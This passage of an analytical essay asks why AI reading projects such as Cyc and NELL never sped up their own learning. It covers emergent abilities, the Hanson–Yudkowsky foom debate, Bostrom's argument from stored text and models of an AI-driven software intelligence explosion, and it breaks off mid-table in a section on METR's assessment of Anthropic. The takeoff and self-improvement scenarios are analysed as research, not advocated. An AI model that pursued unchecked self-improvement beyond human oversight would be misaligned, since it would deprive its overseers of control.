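So learning can accelerate, and Lenat and Feigenbaum were probably right that ordinary human learning does. Frank's data don't show that knowledge causes the acceleration, because children's memory and processing speed also improve as they grow. The models were also very small by current standards.

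In one sense, large models can learn a fact from a single mention, by using text in their prompt. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) reports that a model trained on twenty invented facts, one after another, correctly answered 77.4 percent of questions that required applying or combining new facts stated in its prompt. But repeated training on a single statement of a fact sometimes left the model unable to answer any question about it. In those cases, 69 percent of its wrong answers contained material from a fact it had learned later. Training on varied examples reduced that figure to 1 percent.

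Lenat's loop needs learning that is both quick and permanent. A language model learns quickly from text in its context, but this leaves its weights unchanged. Training changes the weights, but it usually needs many mentions of a fact and can interfere with what the model has already learned. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) gives an extreme example, in which a small model trained on the same documents 100 times. Its loss fell and then levelled off, while its recall of the facts peaked after three to five passes and then collapsed.

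### The dispute over abrupt abilities

Smoothly falling loss doesn't rule out sudden changes in what a model can do. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On some tasks, models had performed no better than chance until they reached a certain size, and then performed far better. Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models, which would make surprises from further scaling more likely.

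Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that the jumps might be a mirage created by the choice of metric. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains their argument that scores can jump sharply on a test that gives credit only for completely correct answers, even while the probability of each correct token improves smoothly.

A long task shows how this happens, because errors multiply over its steps as they do in deep reading. If errors are independent, a model that gets each step right with probability p completes a task of n steps with probability pⁿ. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to find the longest task that a model completes with probability s:

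H = ln(s) ÷ ln(p)

In the table, each row halves the error rate of the row above.

| Accuracy per step | Gain over the row above | Success on a 50-step task | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84% | | 0.02% | 4 |
| 92% | 8 points | 1.5% | 8 |
| 96% | 4 points | 13% | 17 |
| 98% | 2 points | 36% | 34 |
| 99% | 1 point | 61% | 69 |
| 99.5% | 0.5 points | 78% | 138 |

Each improvement adds less accuracy per step than the last, but doubles the length of task the model can manage. On the 50-step task, the first improvement is the largest but has almost no visible effect, and the next three take the system from nearly useless to fairly reliable. Anyone who had measured accuracy per step could have predicted this. But a customer who needs all 50 steps done would still see a real change, so the reply by Schaeffer and colleagues is a strong argument against a discontinuity but only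 a weak one against a threshold of usefulness.

In real models, the per-step accuracy p does not stay constant. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each paired with a number, and asked them to keep a running total as new words came in, so the models needed neither outside knowledge nor a plan. Accuracy fell as the task went on, partly because models made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. Making the models larger did not remove this effect, but letting them reason before answering did. Without such reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 could not manage four steps in a single turn, while R1, a version trained to reason, managed more than 100. A forecast based only on model size would have missed this gain, which came from a change of method.

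Later work suggests that some jumps in ability are more than artefacts of scoring. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a model can't solve unless it has a minimum number of layers. A shallower model still can't solve it if the metric is changed. Real thresholds are therefore possible, but this result doesn't establish how many of the abilities reported in 2022 had one.

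*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) studied models of five sizes, with ten training runs per size that differed in their random starting weights. Some abilities appeared abruptly during training, when the model learned the attention patterns that the task needed, and the timing depended partly on chance. The paper also cites evidence that models of the same size can either solve a task reliably or fail at it, and that success becomes more common as size increases. An average over many runs would then rise smoothly even though each run jumps. A developer who trains only one large model might see a jump that was predictable only as a probability. The models in the study were small, with at most 410 million parameters.

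Other researchers instead plotted abilities against training loss. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes a definition by Du and colleagues, under which an ability is emergent if it is absent at higher training loss and present at lower loss. This puts models of different sizes on one scale, so researchers can look for the loss at which an ability appears. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) mentions another explanation, that larger models are better at using examples and instructions in the prompt. If so, many separate jumps would result from one general improvement.

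The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that smoother metrics remove some of the jumps but not all. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) reports that, as models scale, accuracy on particular tasks often follows a simple curve in controlled experiments but frequently departs from it when models differ in their data and later training. Predicting the average loss is therefore much easier than predicting when a particular ability will arrive.

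### Turning a model back into a knowledge base

A language model's knowledge is hard to inspect, so researchers have tried to extract it as explicit facts. In 2019 Petroni and colleagues showed that a model could act as an implicit knowledge base when given sentences to complete. Later projects tried to extract facts in bulk. *Evaluating the Knowledge Base Completion Potential of GPT* (2023) used GPT-3 to fill gaps in Wikidata, keeping only high-confidence answers. Among the 16 relations on which it did best, precision was above 90 percent for five and above 80 percent for 11. This yielded millions of new facts, but the precision was still below what companies want from their knowledge bases.

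In *GPTKB v1.5* (2025), Hu, Nguyen and colleagues built a knowledge base without starting from an existing database. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for facts about the engineer Vannevar Bush, then asked about every person, place and thing named in the answers, and continued for ten rounds. Another program merged relations with similar names, cutting their number from 936,000 to 381,000. The ontology was in effect created last, whereas Cyc's and NELL's builders had to start with one.

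| | NELL's first run, 2010 | GPTKB v1.5, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Web pages | GPT-4.1 |
| Time | 67 days | 18 days |
| Assertions | 242,453 | 100 million |
| Estimated precision | 74% | 75.5% |

The precision is almost the same, but GPTKB is about 400 times as large. It cost $14,136, or about 0.02 cents for each true assertion, compared with at least 70 cents for an assertion in Cyc. This comparison favours GPTKB because it leaves out the cost of training GPT-4.1. Cyc also consists mainly of general rules, whereas a typical GPTKB assertion is a specific fact, such as that the Merlion statue in Singapore is 8.6 metres tall.

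An automatic check against the web rated 19.5 percent of a sample of GPTKB's assertions false, and people who checked a smaller sample rated 14 percent false. GPTKB lists many marriages under only one of the spouses. *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* (2024), which describes the first version, calls precision the biggest challenge and says larger models alone probably won't solve it, because errors would move to still more obscure subjects.

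*GPTKB Studio* (2026) offers the method for any model and any topic. It presents the output as what a model holds, whether true or false, and leaves checking to outside evidence. It also calls the result a lower bound, since differently worded questions can bring out more facts. GPTKB shows how much a model has absorbed, but extracting the facts doesn't improve the model's reading.

### Lenat and Marcus's proposal for a hybrid

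Lenat and Marcus wanted language models to translate text for Cyc, and Cyc to check the models' statements and supply reasons for them. They also proposed that Cyc generate millions or billions of statements for training future models, including ones that people rarely write down, such as the fact that people believe cats can breathe.

Their plan for reading would have restarted the old loop with a language model as the reader. The model would roughly translate text into logic, and Cyc would repair each translation and check whether it could already prove or disprove the result. To improve the translations, Cyc would turn its existing assertions into English, have the model translate them back, and check the results against the original logic. Hand-built knowledge would then serve as training material for the model, a use not foreseen in the 1987 plan.

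Lenat and Marcus gave a single translation as evidence. They asked GPT-3 to put into Cyc's language a question about whether someone had touched a blue object in Paris on a certain date. The result amazed the Cyc team at first glance, but it had the date touching the object, used the wrong names for several relations, and had no term for "you". Lenat and Marcus thought it might still be easier for Cyc to repair this translation than to start from the English alone. They did not measure how often a repair succeeded or how much staff time it saved, so we can't tell whether machine reading had become less work than hand entry.

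Cyc's checks would also catch some errors better than others. Cyc could use its general knowledge to reject a statement that a person was born after their own child. But two of the models that Hu and colleagues compared gave a wrong birth date for the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever, and a date that is off by a few months or years doesn't violate common sense. To correct such a date, Cyc would need a reliable source for it, and Lenat and Marcus say that Cyc looks up most facts of this kind on the internet or in databases.

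## Competing explanations of why the acceleration did not come

None of these projects produced a system that learned faster and faster by reading, and the people who built or watched them disagree about why. The five common explanations imply different remedies and therefore different predictions.

| What held the projects back | What should speed up learning | What should do little good |
|---|---|---|
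| They had too little knowledge | A much larger knowledge base | Better methods with a small base |
| Their symbols had no connection to the world | Senses, a body or a part in people's activities | More text or more assertions |
| Reasoning over a large base costs too much | Ways to search fewer chains of rules | More assertions, which make the search longer |
| Hand-made categories don't fit language | Categories learned from text | More work on the ontology |
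| Nobody outside could test them | Public tests and published errors | More work in private |

Language models provide one test of all five explanations, because they learned from text without a hand-built knowledge base. Several older projects provide other tests, because each removed one of these obstacles and left the rest in place.

### Too little knowledge

Lenat's usual explanation was that Cyc did not yet contain enough knowledge. Vaughan Pratt, a Stanford computer scientist, found plenty of gaps when he visited the project in 1994 with a list of questions. Finney (2001) summarizes Pratt's account in *Re*, a message to an online mailing list. Cyc contained the fact that bread is a food but could not conclude that bread isn't a drink, because nobody had entered the rule that food and drink normally exclude each other. It contained the facts that a lack of food causes hunger and that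 people can die of starvation, but no link between hunger and starvation. It had the relative sizes of the planets but not their actual sizes. Pratt asked hardly any of the questions on his list because they were obviously too hard for Cyc.

A knowledge base that is too small would have gaps like these, but size alone doesn't determine how many. Ten thousand kinds of living things form about 50 million pairs, and for nearly every pair Cyc needed to know that nothing belongs to both kinds, as with moose and mice. Lenat and Marcus explain that the staff handled this by importing the standard biological classification and adding one rule that two groups are separate unless one belongs to the other. Food and drink have no such ready-made classification, so someone had to notice the gap before it could be filled.

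Lenat's view that competence requires an enormous amount of knowledge has held up well. At a generous 100 bits per assertion, Cyc's 30 million assertions total three billion bits. By Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate, a language model with seven billion parameters, which is small by current standards, could hold almost five times as much.

He was wrong that a large hand-entered base has to come first. Language models did not need one, and copies saved late in training learned new facts no faster than copies saved earlier. Cyc grew thirtyfold between 1995 and 2022 without any published sign of acceleration. Its design is very different from a language model's, though, so nobody can rule out that it would have accelerated at a billion assertions.

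### Symbols without a world

Other critics thought that no number of assertions would be enough, because the symbols in a knowledge base mean nothing to the system that stores them. Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, made this case in his 1991 reply to Lenat and Feigenbaum. He argued that a symbol's meaning depends on how its owner uses it in particular situations and in dealing with other people and things. The sentences in an encyclopedia mean something only to readers, who can act on them. Smith therefore treated participation and action as central, where Lenat and Feigenbaum had emphasized stored knowledge. He also complained that the two had gone straight from broad intuitions to detailed plans, with little theory in between.

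The word "now" is a simple example of the difficulty. Cyc could record that a shop opens at nine and closes at five, and its contexts could limit that assertion to weekdays. But to work out whether the shop is open now, it needs a connection to the world in the form of a clock.

Lenat never accepted that an intelligent machine needs a body. Lenat and Marcus list senses and movement among the things a trustworthy AI should have, but only as far as a given application requires, and they expected many applications to need little or none. They conceded that it may be impossible to express in English what a cat looks like or how to use a can opener.

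If Smith's argument is a prediction about performance, language models are evidence against it. RoBERTa, the model behind Aristo's best solver, had processed only text, yet that solver answered 88 percent of the eighth-grade science questions correctly. Smith's argument holds up better as the weaker claim that meaning depends on use. Text is a huge record of how people use words. "Cookies" appears near "bake" in some sentences and near "delete" in others, and a language model learns both patterns from thousands of examples. In Cyc, a symbol had only the uses that staff thought to write down. Smith seems to have been right about what Cyc lacked, but text supplied more of it than his argument suggests.

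High scores don't show whether a model understands the words it uses. Lenat and Marcus thought that chatbots understood very little. In their example, ChatGPT said that Romeo commits suicide at the end of the play, then said there was no way to know whether he dies during it. That model dates from early 2023, and such examples go out of date quickly. It is also unclear how much sensory input would add, because many later models train on images as well as text, so their results don't show what text alone could have achieved.

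### How chains of rules multiply

An inference engine can fail to answer a question even when its knowledge base contains everything needed, because it has to find the right rules among millions. If ten rules could apply at each step of an argument, there are ten possible chains of one step, a hundred of two steps, and 10ⁿ of n steps. The argument in the first section that a parent is smiling takes about eight steps. The table shows how many chains a blind search might have to try with ten applicable rules at each step, and how many if the knowledge base grows until twenty apply.

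| Steps | Ten rules apply at each step | Twenty rules apply at each step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 |
| 2 | 100 | 400 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 160,000 |
| 8 | 100 million | 25.6 billion |

At a million chains per second, the eight-step search takes less than two minutes with ten rules per step and about seven hours with twenty. This is a problem for Lenat's forecast, because Cyc was supposed to use what it knew to interpret what it read. If new assertions slow every inference, the reading rate r(K) can fall as the knowledge base grows.

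Choosing rules well helps far more than using a faster computer. With ten rules per step, a computer a thousand times faster can search only three steps further. An engine that can discard eight of the ten rules at each step has only 256 eight-step chains to try.

Lenat and Marcus write that Cyc could draw tens of billions of new conclusions in a single step, or about a thousand for each assertion it held. If each further step multiplied the total by a thousand, it would pass a trillion trillion at the sixth step.

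Most AI systems use a simpler logic, which is faster but can't express a sentence about what one government wants another to believe. Cyc's builders kept the richer logic. To gain speed, they also stored assertions in other forms and wrote a specialized reasoner for each form. One of these reasoners handles questions such as whether Austin is in the Milky Way. People state the seven direct links in a chain of eight places, each inside the next: Austin, Travis County, Texas, the United States, North America, the Earth, the solar system and the Milky Way. The reasoner works out all 28 pairs in advance, so it can answer the question by looking up one of them.

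Other reasoners solve quadratic equations or balance chemical equations. When Cyc was too slow for a new application, the staff showed its chain of reasoning to human experts and asked how they avoided so many steps. Their answers often led to a new reasoner. Cyc had 20 reasoners by 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023. It also had a general theorem prover as a last resort, but it timed out on more than a million queries in a row. The team switched the prover off around 2013, and Lenat reported that the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a bit faster.

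According to Lenat and Marcus, Cyc often produces arguments of a hundred steps within seconds. If so, its builders largely solved the problem of slow reasoning, yet its reading still did not accelerate. Slow reasoning therefore can't be the whole explanation, though working on it may have taken up years of the project's time.

Cyc's staff added an average of about 30 ways of reasoning a year, eventually reaching over a thousand, and any new subject might need another. This weakens Lenat and Feigenbaum's 1987 claim that researchers already understood reasoning well enough. Even if Cyc had started to collect knowledge by reading, people might still have had to write new reasoners before Cyc could use it.

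A language model does roughly the same amount of computation for each word it produces, whatever the question. When it reasons at length before answering, it writes out one chain of reasoning or a few, and chooses each step by its probability instead of searching through every rule that fits. It can choose badly, and its chain is harder to check than one of Cyc's, but the amount of computation grows with the length of the chain, not with the number of possible chains.

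### Categories made by hand

In *The binding roots of symbolic AI*, the computer scientist Yuret (1996) called Cyc's goal respectable but argued that its method was inadequate because it represented knowledge explicitly, put it all in a single uniform framework, and relied mainly on deduction. Lenat and Marcus later conceded much of the point about a single framework. They described assuming that one representation would be enough as a trap, which the team escaped by building the specialized reasoners.

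The people who wrote explicit categories had to use a great deal of judgement. Lenat and Marcus give the example of a sentence about leading a horse into a barn "while its head was still wet". Readers know that the head belongs to the horse, and that if "head" is changed to "roof", the roof belongs to the barn. A member of staff would then write that horses have heads and barns don't, and look for the most general version that is still normally true, such as that animals have heads. Software helped by suggesting broader terms, so that "Different horses don't share a leg" could become "different physical objects don't share physical parts". It could not safely go much further, because different objects can share an owner or a country of origin, so a person had to decide where to stop.

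Lenat thought that imperfect categories did little harm. He recalled a Japanese project that began by dividing things with souls from things without. It put large trees in the first group and small trees in the second, so its builders had to state twice that trees need water and sunlight. That is a reasonable defence of how a knowledge base stores facts, but it doesn't help a program that has to read, because each division is another choice the program can get wrong. For example, a text that mentions a tree may not give its height.

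Language also has far more categories than anyone could list in advance, as IBM found when it counted the kinds of answer in *Jeopardy!* clues. TextRunner did without a list of relations, but it stored strings of words that an inference engine could not combine. Besides dropping the hand-made categories, a program needs some way to tell that "is mayor of" and "runs the city of" mean nearly the same thing. A language model learns this from the similar sentences in which people use the two phrases, without anyone having to decide whether they are one relation or two.

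Of the five explanations, this one best fits the later success of language models. But it is hard to say how much of that success came from learned categories, since their developers also used far more computing power than the earlier projects had. The value of adding explicit categories to a language model, as Lenat and Marcus proposed, is still uncertain.

### Projects that outsiders could not test

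In 1993 the journal *Artificial Intelligence* published reviews of Lenat and Guha's book about Cyc, including Elkan and Greiner's *D. B. Lenat and R. V. Guha, Building Large Knowledge-Based Systems*. Guha and Lenat replied that Cyc was an engineering effort to build a shared resource for many programs, "not an experiment whose sole purpose is to test a hypothesis". They thought that content was the bottleneck in AI and that researchers could get only so far by adjusting architecture, implementation and representation. They had changed Cyc's own code only when some assertion or behaviour required it.

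An engineering project doesn't need a hypothesis, but it still needs to show that the product works. For Cyc, this would have meant comparing programs that used it with similar programs that did not. In the same reply, Guha and Lenat expected the most promising early uses to be fairly mundane, such as smarter spreadsheets and better access to databases. Success at these would have been weak evidence that Cyc was getting closer to learning by itself.

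Cyc apparently did well in one outside test. In July 1998 the Pentagon gave Cyc and a dozen other AI systems 300 pages of difficult material to encode, then asked them complicated strategic questions. According to Cycorp, Cyc scored higher than all the others combined. Finney thought this was consistent with the gaps that Pratt had found. In his view, Cyc was good at combining facts that people had entered, and its staff had years of practice at entering them, but the test did not measure common sense. He took it as a bad sign that, as far as he could find, nobody had repeated Pratt's kind of visit in the seven years since.

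Project Halo and NELL were more open than Cycorp and did not accelerate either, so secrecy doesn't explain why learning failed to speed up. Open testing seems to have mattered more for what each group did next. NELL's researchers could see where it was failing and had shifted towards neural networks by 2017. Aristo's team adopted language models soon after they became available, because the exam scores left little doubt that they were better. Cycorp kept to largely the same plan for almost forty years, but it also had a business to run, so the lack of public tests may be only part of the reason.

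### Hanson and Yudkowsky on Cyc

In late 2008 Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on a blog whether an AI could improve itself from far below human intelligence to far above it within days. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts, in which "foom" means such a takeoff. As Hanson understood him, Yudkowsky thought this could happen because an AI, unlike a person, can change its own basic architecture.

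Cyc came up because Yudkowsky had called Eurisko perhaps the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built, and added that Lenat had made it "before he started wasting his life on Cyc". Hanson replied that anyone who admired Eurisko so much should take seriously the lesson Lenat drew from it. Hanson summarized that lesson as "architecture is overrated", meaning that AI systems learn slowly mainly because they have so little knowledge.

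Hanson concluded that if architecture matters less than content, a program has less to gain from redesigning itself, so a sudden takeoff is less plausible. He also concluded that human-level AI was probably not close, because Cyc, in his view the best collection of knowledge available, still held only a small part of common sense. He suggested checking Lenat's theory by seeing whether serious AI projects wanted to import Cyc's knowledge and translate it into their own representations, as they should if a large stock of knowledge is so valuable.

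Lenat's theory does not fully support the first conclusion. Hanson used its claim that content matters more than architecture, but left out the feedback that was supposed to produce acceleration, in which learning improves reading and so speeds up further learning. Still, a takeoff driven by reading would probably be slower than one driven by redesign, and Lenat and Feigenbaum had allowed about ten years for it.

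Yudkowsky answered that Cyc consisted almost entirely of "fake knowledge". As a test, he proposed replacing every English name in an AI program with a random symbol and seeing what the program could still do. Deep Blue would play chess exactly as before. Cyc might still be able to count and check some simple sets of axioms, but in his view the rest was bogus. He added that Cyc had no way to reason about probabilities, make decisions, sense or act.

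Under the test, the rule "if x is a person and the parent of y, then x loves y" might become "if G1(x) and G2(x, y), then G3(x, y)". The inference engine still draws the same conclusions, but nobody can tell whether the rule is about parents who love their children or companies that insure their subsidiaries. Lenat and colleagues had used much the same device on a doctor's rule in 1985, and their remedy was to connect the symbols to more general knowledge. This could work in principle, because each further rule about G1, G2 and G3 excludes some interpretations, and enough rules might leave only one. Yudkowsky thought that nobody could get knowledge into a computer this way.

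Hanson objected that people would fail the test too. Conversation is a kind of action, he wrote, and a person could no longer converse if random symbols replaced every word they heard or spoke. Yudkowsky then brought up chimpanzees, whose brains resemble ours and are far more sophisticated than Cyc. A trainer can teach a chimpanzee to hold up signs for "Paris", "is capital of" and "France" in the right order, but can't explain to it that Paris is the capital of France. Hanson replied that computers already do many things that chimpanzees can't. He thought researchers should develop whatever weak ability was most likely to lead to stronger ones, but that nobody knew yet whether answering encyclopedia questions was the best choice.

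### The debate after language models

The result of Yudkowsky's test on a language model depends on when the tokens are renamed. A model processes each token as a number and starts with random weights, so it would learn equally well if someone consistently replaced each token in the training text with its own meaningless one. Anyone with the list of replacements could then have a normal conversation with it. If someone renamed the tokens only after training, the model would produce nonsense, just as Hanson said a person would. Meaningless names therefore don't prevent a system from having knowledge. How much it learns about the relations between its symbols matters more, and language models learned far more of these relations from text than people ever typed into Cyc.

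Yudkowsky was right that Cyc would not lead to general AI, and that its architecture was a large part of the problem. TextRunner had already processed more than a billion web pages, so a lack of text can't explain why it fell so far short of later language models, which had a better method and much more computing power. His complaint about probabilities also seems justified, since language models use them throughout.

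Later evidence supports his chimpanzee argument less well. Language models trained only on text could state that Paris is the capital of France, although they lacked a chimpanzee's senses and most of its other abilities. Hanson also understood him to expect success from mathematical insight into much better architectures. A new method did matter, but much of the later progress came from making models larger and training them on more text.

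This last point favours Hanson, who had stressed the importance of content, but he was wrong about where the content would come from. Developers trained the leading language models on ordinary web pages and books, which are much messier than Cyc but far more plentiful. His suggestion that answering encyclopedia questions might lead to stronger abilities looks good in hindsight, although he gave it only as a possibility.

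Both men later returned to the wider argument. In 2017 Yudkowsky wrote about AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It beat earlier versions that had learned from human games, and he counted this as evidence against Hanson because the program became stronger without the knowledge people had built up about Go. The example supports him on architecture. But a Go program can practice on an unlimited number of games, and the rules determine who won each one. A program that reads encyclopedias has no comparable way to check what it has learned.

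When AI Impacts interviewed Hanson in 2019, he thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away. He saw intelligence as a collection of many tools, none of them fully general, and expected progress to consist mostly of small steps. As evidence, he said that in every academic field the most cited papers receive only a small share of all citations. He accepted that the first version of DeepMind's AlphaGo was a fairly large step, but thought it was in line with the previous 70 years of innovation in computing. His view could be changed by examples of a single innovation that greatly improved a system's performance, or by evidence that the architecture of human brains differs in important ways from that of other primates' brains.

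Language models are a good candidate for the first, and AI has advanced much faster since 2019 than a forecast of a century or more would suggest. This counts against Hanson's views on architecture and timing. It is weaker evidence for the kind of takeoff the two men were debating, because human researchers found the new method and then spent years improving it.

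## Testing present claims of sudden gains

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued mostly by analogy, because in 2008 nobody had measured how much an AI system could speed up work on its successor. By late 2026 such measurements existed, and some forecasters were using them to predict a steep rise in AI capability within a year or two. The reading projects suggest five questions to ask about these forecasts.

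| Question | What happened with the reading projects |
|---|---|
| Which quantity should feed back on itself? | Lenat's loop needed common sense, but text mostly supplied stated facts |
| Has anyone measured the strength of the feedback? | Nobody tested one reader on Cyc at several sizes, and NELL's yield of correct facts fell by almost half in 67 days |
| Has the unit stayed fixed? | Lenat counted articles, then entries, then assertions, with thresholds from one million to a hundred million |
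| Do outsiders run the test? | Cyc's clients kept their evaluations private, and Project Halo's exam was a rare exception |
| Has the date moved at each review? | Lenat's moved from 1994 to about 2005 and then to 2007, and after that he gave none |

Only the strength of the feedback decides whether progress will accelerate, so a forecast could do badly on the other four questions and still come true. Those questions matter because they affect how soon anyone would notice that a forecast had failed. Lenat could keep expecting the crossover for decades partly because the threshold kept moving and no outsider could report that Cyc's reading had not improved.

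### Bostrom's argument from stored text

Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, made an argument much like Lenat's that did not need a hand-built knowledge base. In *Superintelligence* (2014) he described the speed of an AI's improvement with a simple formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the skilled effort put into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard that system is to improve. Bostrom thought recalcitrance could be low if much of what the system lacks already exists in a usable form. People have stored a great deal of knowledge as text, so a machine that learned to read at roughly an adult's level could take it in at a computer's speed and might improve a lot in a short time.

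Far more text exists than any person could read. Someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would finish about 2.2 billion words in 50 years. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates the stock of public text written by people, adjusted for quality and repetition, at about 300 trillion tokens. Reading all of it would take roughly 100,000 such readers 50 years.

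Bostrom's argument concerns a one-time gain from reading a limited stock of written material. The gain becomes self-reinforcing only if the knowledge a machine absorbs also makes it a better reader, and the experiments on saved copies of language models found no such effect late in training. Bostrom didn't quantify "reading well" or say when the gain would occur, so there is no measure or forecast to track over time. Outsiders can still test the idea because some developers publish their models.

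Language models learned to read from the same text that supplied their knowledge, so their skill and knowledge grew together. The argument assumes instead that a machine first learns to read and then turns to a body of text it has never seen. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens in 2020, and Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion in 2024, an increase of about 2.7-fold a year. Bostrom was right that existing text would supply most of the knowledge an AI needed, but the gain came over several generations of models, each with somewhat better reading ability and somewhat more knowledge than the one before.

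### How much text is left

If training text kept growing 2.7-fold a year, a model would use all 300 trillion tokens around 2027. Villalobos and colleagues put the date between 2026 and 2032. Epoch AI, the research group behind the estimate, gives the stock a 90 percent confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens. At that growth rate, this tenfold range changes the date by less than two and a half years.

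The Chinchilla formula gives a rough estimate of how much models would gain from the unread text. Going from 15 trillion training tokens to 300 trillion would lower a model's loss by about 0.02, compared with 0.26 for going from 10 billion to 100 billion. This extrapolates far beyond the original runs, and the dispute over abrupt abilities showed that a small drop in loss can make a large difference on long tasks. Still, the unread text doesn't look like it could produce a sudden gain with present methods.

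Forecasts of when AI developers will run out of training text have some of the same faults as Cyc's forecasts. Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of ML data?*, expected developers to exhaust high-quality text before 2026 and low-quality text between 2030 and 2050. Two years later the researchers replaced the two grades with a single adjusted stock, which changed both the unit and the date. Quach (2024), in *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast?*, reported a projection that the largest models could run out of new text that year, although the study's leader did not expect a real shortage for companies until at least the end of the decade. Treating the end of the text as a firm limit on AI would be a mistake, especially since developers now get much of their progress from training on problems with checkable answers.

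Bostrom's argument could also apply in another form. A three-year-old has heard about 24 million words, or about a ten-millionth of the stock of text. If someone found a way for machines to learn from text as efficiently as children learn from speech, machines could suddenly learn much more from the same stock. The new method would cause a discontinuity, but the record of reading projects doesn't help predict when, or whether, one will occur.

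### Discovery in mathematics

Lenat and Feigenbaum thought that reading would take a system to the frontier of human knowledge, after which it would have to make discoveries of its own. In mathematics, AI systems went past that frontier in 2026. In September OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, which proves that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours, as Live Science (September 2026) reported in *Why would you ruin your career?*

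The 1987 graph left open whether the discovery curve would bend up or down beyond the frontier, and a few spectacular proofs can't settle that. Settling it requires measuring how the yield changes as discoveries accumulate. Lenat did this for AM, whose yield fell sharply. A similar test today would count how many open problems a system solves with a fixed amount of computing power, both with and without access to its own earlier results. If the system solves more each year only because its owner runs more agents, its progress would resemble TextRunner's improvement when it had more pages to search.

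Mathematics has one large advantage over reading for a self-improving system, because a proof checker rejects faulty proofs however plausible they look. A program can therefore train on its own proofs without its errors spreading, whereas NELL could not identify which of its beliefs were wrong. AI research has this advantage only partly, since researchers can test a new training method by running it, but this takes time and computing power, and someone still has to judge whether the resulting score measures anything useful.

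### A feedback condition for AI research

Most current forecasts of a sudden rise in capability assume that AI will take over the work of improving AI. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson modelled this in 2025, and Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* summarizes their argument. They considered only software improvements (better architectures, training methods and data) on a fixed stock of chips. Better software gives a company more capable automated researchers, who improve the software further. But researchers make the easiest improvements first, so each new one takes more work.

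A simple formula shows how these two forces compare. Let S be the quality of the software, measured by how much it gets out of the same chips, and let E be all the research done so far. Suppose that

S = E^r

so that each doubling of total research gives r doublings of software. Once AI does all the research, the amount done per year rises in proportion to S. Each doubling of the software then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. If r is above 1, the doublings get shorter and progress accelerates. If r is below 1, they get longer.

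The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months. All times are in months.

| r | First doubling | Third doubling | Fifth doubling | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 6 | 10.9 | 19.7 | 59 |
| 1.0 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 30 |
| 1.3 | 6 | 4.4 | 3.2 | 22 |
| 2.0 | 6 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 17 |

The growth equation for reading had the same dividing line, between a reading rate proportional to the knowledge base and one that rises faster than that, but Eth and Davidson had data. If research effort grows by a steady percentage each year, r is the growth rate of the software divided by the growth rate of the effort. Eth and Davidson collected estimates of how fast AI software had improved in several fields and compared them with growth in the number of researchers. Software had probably grown faster, so r is probably above 1.

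*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a 2025 follow-up, gives about a 60 percent chance that such a loop would fit more than three years of progress into less than one, and about a 20 percent chance that it would fit in more than ten years of progress. By AI Impacts' measure, three years of progress in one year is a jump of two years, and ten years of progress in one is a jump of nine, just short of the ten that AI Impacts requires. So the paper mainly forecasts a large change in growth rate. Anyone living through it would find it very sudden, but a survey of past discontinuities would mostly leave such cases out.

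### Computing power and experiments

Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and a larger automated workforce would have to share the same chips. Eth and Davidson considered this objection, along with the related one that training each new model can take months. They thought both constraints would slow progress but saw plausible ways around them, since better algorithms have reduced the computing power that experiments and training runs need.

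The objection also affects the estimate of r, because the number of researchers leaves out the growth in computing power. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, that includes both:

speed of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research computing power^0.45

Suppose, for illustration, that each year the number of researchers grows by 20 percent, while the software and the computing power for experiments both double. If only researchers count as input, r is about 3.8, far above the dividing line. But by Tadepalli's formula, total research input grows by about 51 percent a year, so each doubling of input gives only about 1.7 doublings of software.

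If AI takes over the research while the stock of chips stays fixed, doubling the software doubles the labour but yields only 0.55 of a doubling in research input. That produces 0.55 × 1.7, or about 0.93, of a further doubling in software. Each improvement therefore leads to a slightly smaller one, and progress slows. If better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs in the same proportion, each doubling of the software leads to 1.7 more, and progress accelerates strongly.

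The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether experiments get cheaper as fast as AI researchers get better. Someone could measure this by tracking the cost of testing a typical idea. The answer probably varies by research question, because small experiments may settle some questions while others appear only in the largest models.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, made the most direct measurement so far. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on eleven weeks of work with the company's internal data and about 15 interviews with its staff. The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmark scores into one scale.

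METR compared the year since October 2025 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main results:

| Analysis | Speed compared with the earlier period |
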